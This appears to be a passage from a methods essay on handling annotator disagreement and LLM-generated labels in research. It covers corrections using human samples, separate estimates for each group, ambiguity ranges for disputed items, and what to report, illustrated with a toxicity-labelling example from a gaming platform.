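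On sarcasm, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on majority labels was 0.216 away from the human split on average. This training had made the model nearly certain even about items that divided people. The full method reduced the distance to 0.146 and raised accuracy slightly, from 84.4% to 85.6%. Training the model only to give reasons and confidence scores achieved most of the improvement, reducing the distance to 0.158. A model trained on offensive language and tested on sarcasm was 0.265 away, so a project would need human splits from its own task.

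The reasons are less trustworthy than the percentages because GPT-4o saw how the annotators had split before it wrote the examples the model learned from. Explanations written this way may be plausible guesses about why the annotators disagreed rather than reasons any of them had.

Together, these results support using forecasts to choose which items people should label next. Before relying on forecasts for anything more, a project should test them on contested items that have many human labels and compare them with a fixed guess. It should also store each forecast in its own field, so that nobody later mistakes a predicted 60% for real people's answers.

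### Whether keeping every reading protects bad labels

Critics can object that preserving disagreement also preserves labels that should be thrown out. One annotator may have clicked at random, and another may think that insults to a minority are harmless. If the project keeps every label, a classifier trained on them will learn a little from both annotators.

Keeping a disputed label does not mean endorsing it. Labels from random clicking rarely remain after a second check. When the task is to apply a definition, a label that ignores the codebook is wrong, even if the annotator sincerely holds the view behind it. When the task is to describe a population, prejudice is part of what the project set out to measure, and deleting prejudiced labels would make the population look more tolerant than it is. The platform can still refuse to act on those labels.

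Majority voting does not protect against prejudice. If most annotators see nothing wrong with a slur, the vote keeps their label and discards the labels of those who objected.

However, asking annotators to reconsider their labels finds slips but usually misses prejudice, because a prejudiced annotator will tend to stand by the label. Many datasets also leave the slips in. The Learning With Disagreements competition used the first round of labels from *VariErr NLI*, before the annotators had withdrawn about 15% of the different labels, so a system could score well partly by predicting mistakes.

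The number of annotators who support a minority label is also an unreliable filter. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* counted an item as contested only if at least two annotators disagreed with the majority, which removes many careless clicks. But that rule would keep a disagreement that came from two annotators' shared prejudice and discard an objection from the only annotator who belongs to the community under attack.

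Choosing the jury can make matters worse as well as better. Gordon and colleagues present their method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", but a platform that wanted to hide fewer comments could fill its jury with people who rarely find anything toxic. The jury's composition would at least be on record, so outsiders could object to it.

Someone has to decide which reasons disqualify a label, and that decision is a policy choice rather than a measurement. Suppose one of the four people who called the game comment non-toxic explained that women should expect such remarks. If the label records whether the rule applies, the rule has no such exception, so the team can set that label aside and report a split of six to three, with a note on what it removed. If the label records what players think, the team keeps it and the split stays at six to four.

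## Carrying unresolved labels into results and reports

However the votes on a comment split, the platform eventually has to turn them into a result, such as the share of comments that are toxic. How it counts disputed comments can change that result or even reverse it. Suppose the platform tests a message that reminds players to be kind. Clearly toxic comments fall from 30% to 25%, but borderline teasing, which the team could not agree how to label, rises from 5% to 12%. Toxicity fell by five points if the team counts disputed comments as non-toxic, but rose by two points, from 35% to 37%, if it counts them as toxic.

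In a comparison like this, where the doubtful labels fall matters more than how many there are. Yang and Wang (2026) demonstrate this in *Benchmark Illusion* with a simulated drug trial in which annotators read patients' notes for side effects. The drug's true effect was 1.0. An annotator who got 15% of the labels wrong at random produced an estimate of 0.62. A second annotator was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and almost none among untreated patients, producing an estimate of 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate but missed side effects mostly among untreated patients, producing an estimate of 1.43.

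Yang and Wang then repeated two published studies with labels from eight models. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, the human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model that came closest to the graders' estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with their scores, lower than the 0.73 of the best-correlated model. In a study of Russian state television, crowdworkers' labels had shown that the news linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this finding.

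The crowdworkers may have been wrong, or it may often be unclear whom a news item credits, since pairs of annotators disagreed on 29% to 66% of the items. Either way, a reader who sees only one model's result can't tell that another model would have reversed it.

### How often model labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this on a much larger scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks from 21 datasets. They tested 2,361 hypotheses a social scientist might have, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and another on the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion from a model's labels as wrong if it differed from the conclusion from the human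 labels on whether there was a significant difference, or on its direction.

| Type of mistake | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where the human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that the human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models, while the very small Llama-3.2-1B did little better than random labels (53%). Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

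Researchers could usually get the result they wanted through their choice of model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before they see any results. They should also fix the rule for counting disputed items in advance, because it leaves just as much room for choice.

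Baumann and colleagues removed every item on which human annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as the truth. Their 31% figure therefore covers only items annotators agreed on, and it does not show how often disputed items would change a conclusion. They also found no link between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion, but this is weak evidence because most of the tasks had perfect agreement once they removed the disputed items.

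Some of the changed conclusions were also close calls. A p-value of 0.04 counts as significant and 0.06 does not, so two careful human teams would sometimes reach opposite conclusions too. Errors were most common near that threshold but remained substantial for much stronger effects. The models in the study are now dated. Larger models did better, but the improvement slowed as size increased.

### Correcting model labels with a human sample

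A project can correct a model's systematic errors if people label a random sample of the same items. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, does this by measuring how far the model is off in the sample and subtracting that from the model's overall result:

corrected share = model's share among all items − (model's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

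If the model marks 40% of all comments toxic, and it marks 40% of the sample toxic where people mark 30%, the corrected share is 40% − 10% = 30%. The 95% confidence interval around it is approximately:

± 1.96 × √(variance of (model's label − human label) / n + variance of model's labels / N)

Here n is the number of comments that people labelled and N is the number that only the model labelled. Because N is usually large, the width depends mainly on how much the differences between human and model labels vary within the sample.

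*Design-based supervised learning*, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies the same idea to regressions, such as one that relates toxicity to a player's age. It gives every comment a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

In the simplest version, the prediction is the model's own label, 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. R is 1 if a person labelled the comment and 0 if not, and π is the comment's chance of entering the human sample. Suppose people label a random 100 of 10,000 comments, so π is 0.01. If the model called one of them toxic and a person called it non-toxic, its corrected value is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1) = −99. This value is meaningless for a single comment, but it offsets about 99 unlabelled comments with the same mistake, each of which still has the value 1, so together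 they average the correct value of zero. The project then runs its regression on the corrected values instead of the model's labels.

In the full version, a separate program first learns to predict the human label from the model's label and other facts about the comment. The correction works even if those predictions are poor, but the team must know π for every comment, and π can't be zero. A team could sample 5% of the comments on which several models agree and 50% of those on which they disagree, then weight the corrections by 20 and 2. If people labeled only the comments on which the models disagreed, the team could not correct mistakes that the models shared.

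#### How much the model's labels add

Egami and colleagues tested their correction method on a toxicity dataset with an older model that got 57% of the labels right. The model's own estimate of the toxic share was off by 35 percentage points on average. With 100 human labels, the correction removed this bias, and 95% intervals contained the true share 94.8% of the time. The typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 from the 100 human labels alone, so the model's labels added almost no accuracy. On a misinformation dataset where the model was right 78% of the time, the correction reduced the typical error from 5.0 to 4.3 points.

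Very poor model labels can make the plain correction less precise than using human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the model's labels get. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping only a model's top label, rather than the probabilities of all labels, can also affect how efficient these corrections are.

Baumann and colleagues tested this type of correction on their own hypotheses. Without it, combining human and model labels produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time. The corrections reduced this to about the intended 5%, but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. A team should therefore estimate how precise its result would be with human labels alone before it adds a model and a correction.

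#### What the methods assume about the human label

Both methods treat the human label as the truth, and Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be sensitive to errors in that label. If the people who label the sample overlook a rule that the model applies correctly, the correction will move a sound result towards their mistake, and the confidence interval will not reflect the error.

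If the label records a population's view, people's answers are the right standard, but the team still has to decide how to combine them. If players split 60 to 40 in favour of "non-toxic" on every comment, one random player per comment will label about 40% of the sample toxic, while a very large panel voting on each comment will label none of it toxic. The correction will move the model's result to whichever figure the team supplies.

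*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines three or more imperfect labels for each item, so it doesn't need a trusted human label. But it assumes that every item has one true label that nobody has observed, so it doesn't solve the problem for comments that support two readings.

### A separate estimate for each group

When groups of people read comments differently, a project can correct the model's result separately for each group. Suppose a model marks 40% of 10,000 comments toxic. Group A is regular players, and group B is players who have faced serious abuse. Each group gets its own random sample of 400 comments, and one member labels each comment. The model marks 160 comments toxic in each sample.

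| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model says toxic, group member says non-toxic | 44 | 14 |
| Model says non-toxic, group member says toxic | 4 | 34 |
| Comments the group calls toxic | 120 of 400 (30%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Group's rate compared with the model's | 10 points lower | 5 points higher |
| Corrected estimate for all 10,000 comments | 30% | 45% |
| 95% confidence interval | ±3.4 points | ±3.5 points |

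Pooling the two samples would give 37.5%, which describes neither group. The pooled figure also depends on recruitment. It would be 31.5% if 90% of the labels came from group A. That could be a fair estimate for all players if group A makes up 90% of them, but it would still hide that group B finds 50% more comments toxic than group A does.

The human labels alone would have given intervals of ±4.5 and ±4.9 points. The model narrowed them because it differed from each group on only 12% of the comments. If it had differed from group A on 20%, with the same ten-point gap overall, group A's interval would have been ±4.4, and the 10,000 model labels would have added almost no precision.

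Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, developed this approach for tasks with no single right label. Their method also decides whom to ask:

1. A model rates every text.
2. The project collects some human ratings at random.
3. A program learns from them which groups' ratings the model predicts worst.
4. The project collects more ratings from those groups in batches, updating the program after each one.
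5. It corrects the model's result for each group, giving each human rating a weight that reflects how likely the project was to collect it.

They tested it on 1,000 ratings of how polite emails were and 1,000 of how offensive Reddit comments were, from people whose age, gender and education were on record. The method could use only 200 of the human ratings in each of 20 trials. Mehrotra and colleagues compared its estimates with each group's average over all the ratings. These are the results for offensiveness by age group, with errors in percentage points:

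| Method | Intervals that contained the group's average | Average error | Error for ages 18–34 | Error for ages 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 12% | 20.1 | 14.1 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.2, told to answer as a member of the group | 13% | 19.7 | 13.1 | 28.4 |
| Correction with randomly chosen human ratings | 95% | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Correction with more ratings from poorly predicted groups | 95% | 6.0 | 7.3 | 5.2 |

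Nearly all of the improvement came from having real ratings from each group. Telling the model to imagine being a member of the group was not an adequate substitute. Choosing whom to ask lowered the error for people over 50 by only 0.4 points and tripled the error for the youngest group. On politeness, it helped the over-50s more, cutting their error from 13.6 to 11.2 points, but the average error across groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help groups that models predict badly, not as a better correction overall.

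Another weakness of the method for research on disagreement is that the program can't tell whether a model predicts a group badly because it misunderstands the group or because the group's members disagree with one another. It may therefore spend the budget on a divided group whose average means little. According to the survey by Xu and Jurgens, group identity does not reliably predict how an individual will label. An estimate of 45% for players who have faced abuse describes the group's answers as a whole, and some members may agree with group A on nearly everything.

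### Ranges for items with more than one right label

Separate estimates suit a label that records what people think. If the label records whether a rule applies, and the rule allows either of two labels, the project can report a range instead.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) proposed ranges for a model's accuracy, counting a label as correct if it is in the item's response set. Its example is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!", which annotators label as derogatory or not. An American may read "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may know it as a wartime slur. If both readings are reasonable, a test with one gold label will wrongly mark down models that give the other label.

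Suppose a model matches the gold label on 80 of 100 comments, and the only flaw in the gold labels is that they omit second right answers. If reviewers estimate that 15 comments have two right labels but don't know which ones, the model's true accuracy is between 80% and 95%, because anywhere from none to all of the 15 could be among its 20 apparent mistakes. If they can identify the 15, and six are among those mistakes, the true accuracy is 86%. If they can only list 15 comments that may have two right labels, and six are among the mistakes, it is between 80% and 86%. Guerdan and colleagues also found a much narrower range when they knew which items were doubtful, but they tested this only on artificial data.

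When reviewers accept both labels for a comment, the model's label always counts as correct. Accepting both labels for more comments can therefore raise the model's score but never lower it, so reviewers should decide when to do this without seeing the model's labels.

Nakamura and colleagues apply a similar idea to research findings. They compute *ambiguity-aware bounds* by counting every ambiguous text first as 0 and then as 1. In the test of the kindness reminder, the share of toxic comments was between 30% and 35% before the reminder and between 25% and 37% after it. These ranges come from the ambiguity of the texts, so collecting more comments would not narrow them, and they do not include sampling error.

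Taken separately, the two ranges allow anything from a fall of ten points to a rise of seven. But a fall of ten points would require the team to count teasing as toxic before the reminder and non-toxic afterwards. If all the disputed comments are the same kind of teasing, only two results are defensible, a fall of five points or a rise of two. The wider range is still a useful check, because the disputed comments may be of several kinds, and a reasonable rule might treat some as toxic and others as harmless.

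To find the ambiguous texts in a large collection, Nakamura and colleagues have several models label everything and treat disagreement among the models as a sign of ambiguity. They then correct the models' estimate using human reviews of a random sample, much as in prediction-powered inference. They advise reviewers to count a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible label, since missing such texts makes the range too narrow. If too many texts are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful.

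The human review matters because models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared seven models' scores for companies' earnings calls. Disagreement among the models was not significantly related to any of five measures of later disagreement among analysts and investors. This test is indirect, since investors disagree for many reasons unrelated to a call's wording, but it does not support using model disagreement on its own.

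### What to report

Readers need enough information to treat the disputed items differently and check whether the finding still holds. Existing guidance covers the model's side well. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every model, version, prompt and setting tried, explaining the final choice, and publishing both human and model labels. The GUIDE-LLM checklist, reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), calls for separate entries when different models served different purposes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) provides examples in Python and R, including ways to account for labelling errors in later statistics.

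With disputed labels, the report also has to say what the label was for, how many items remained in dispute and what the project did with them. For a hypothetical study of the gaming platform, the complete entry might look like this:

| What to report | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the label | To estimate the share of comments that break the platform's rule on insults (definition target, codebook version 3) |
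| Who labelled | A model labelled all 10,000 comments. Two trained moderators, both regular players, independently labelled a random 500 before seeing the model's labels |
| Context given | The ten messages before each comment and the five after it, for the model and the moderators alike |
| Model and prompt | Exact identifier, dates, temperature and full prompt in the appendix. The team also tried two other prompts and a second model, which marked between 36% and 44% of comments toxic |
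| Agreement on each side | 0.62 between the moderators, 0.95 between runs of the model and 0.60 between the model and the moderators, all before any discussion |
| Disputed items | 30 of the 500 (6%): 18 irreconcilable and 12 unresolved because the team ran out of time |
| Rule for disputed items | Chosen before the analysis: publish the result under both readings, and leave these comments up on the platform |
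| Model's result without correction | 40% toxic, both overall and in the sample |
| Result if disputed comments are non-toxic | 165 of the 500 are toxic, so the corrected share is 33% (±3.2 points) |
| Result if disputed comments are toxic | 195 of the 500 are toxic, so the corrected share is 39% (±3.0 points) |
| Where to find the labels | A public file with every first label, reason and final status, but no names |

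Suppose the platform had promised to keep toxic comments below 35%. The estimate meets that target under the first reading and misses it under the second. Even under the first, the interval extends to about 36%, so the platform can't yet say it kept its promise. Labelling more comments would narrow the intervals, but the six-point gap between the readings would remain until someone decided how the rule applies to teasing.

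If the label had recorded players' views instead, each of the two results would be for a group of players rather than a reading of the rule. The report would then need to state how the project recruited each group, how many of its members labelled comments, and how much they disagreed with each other.
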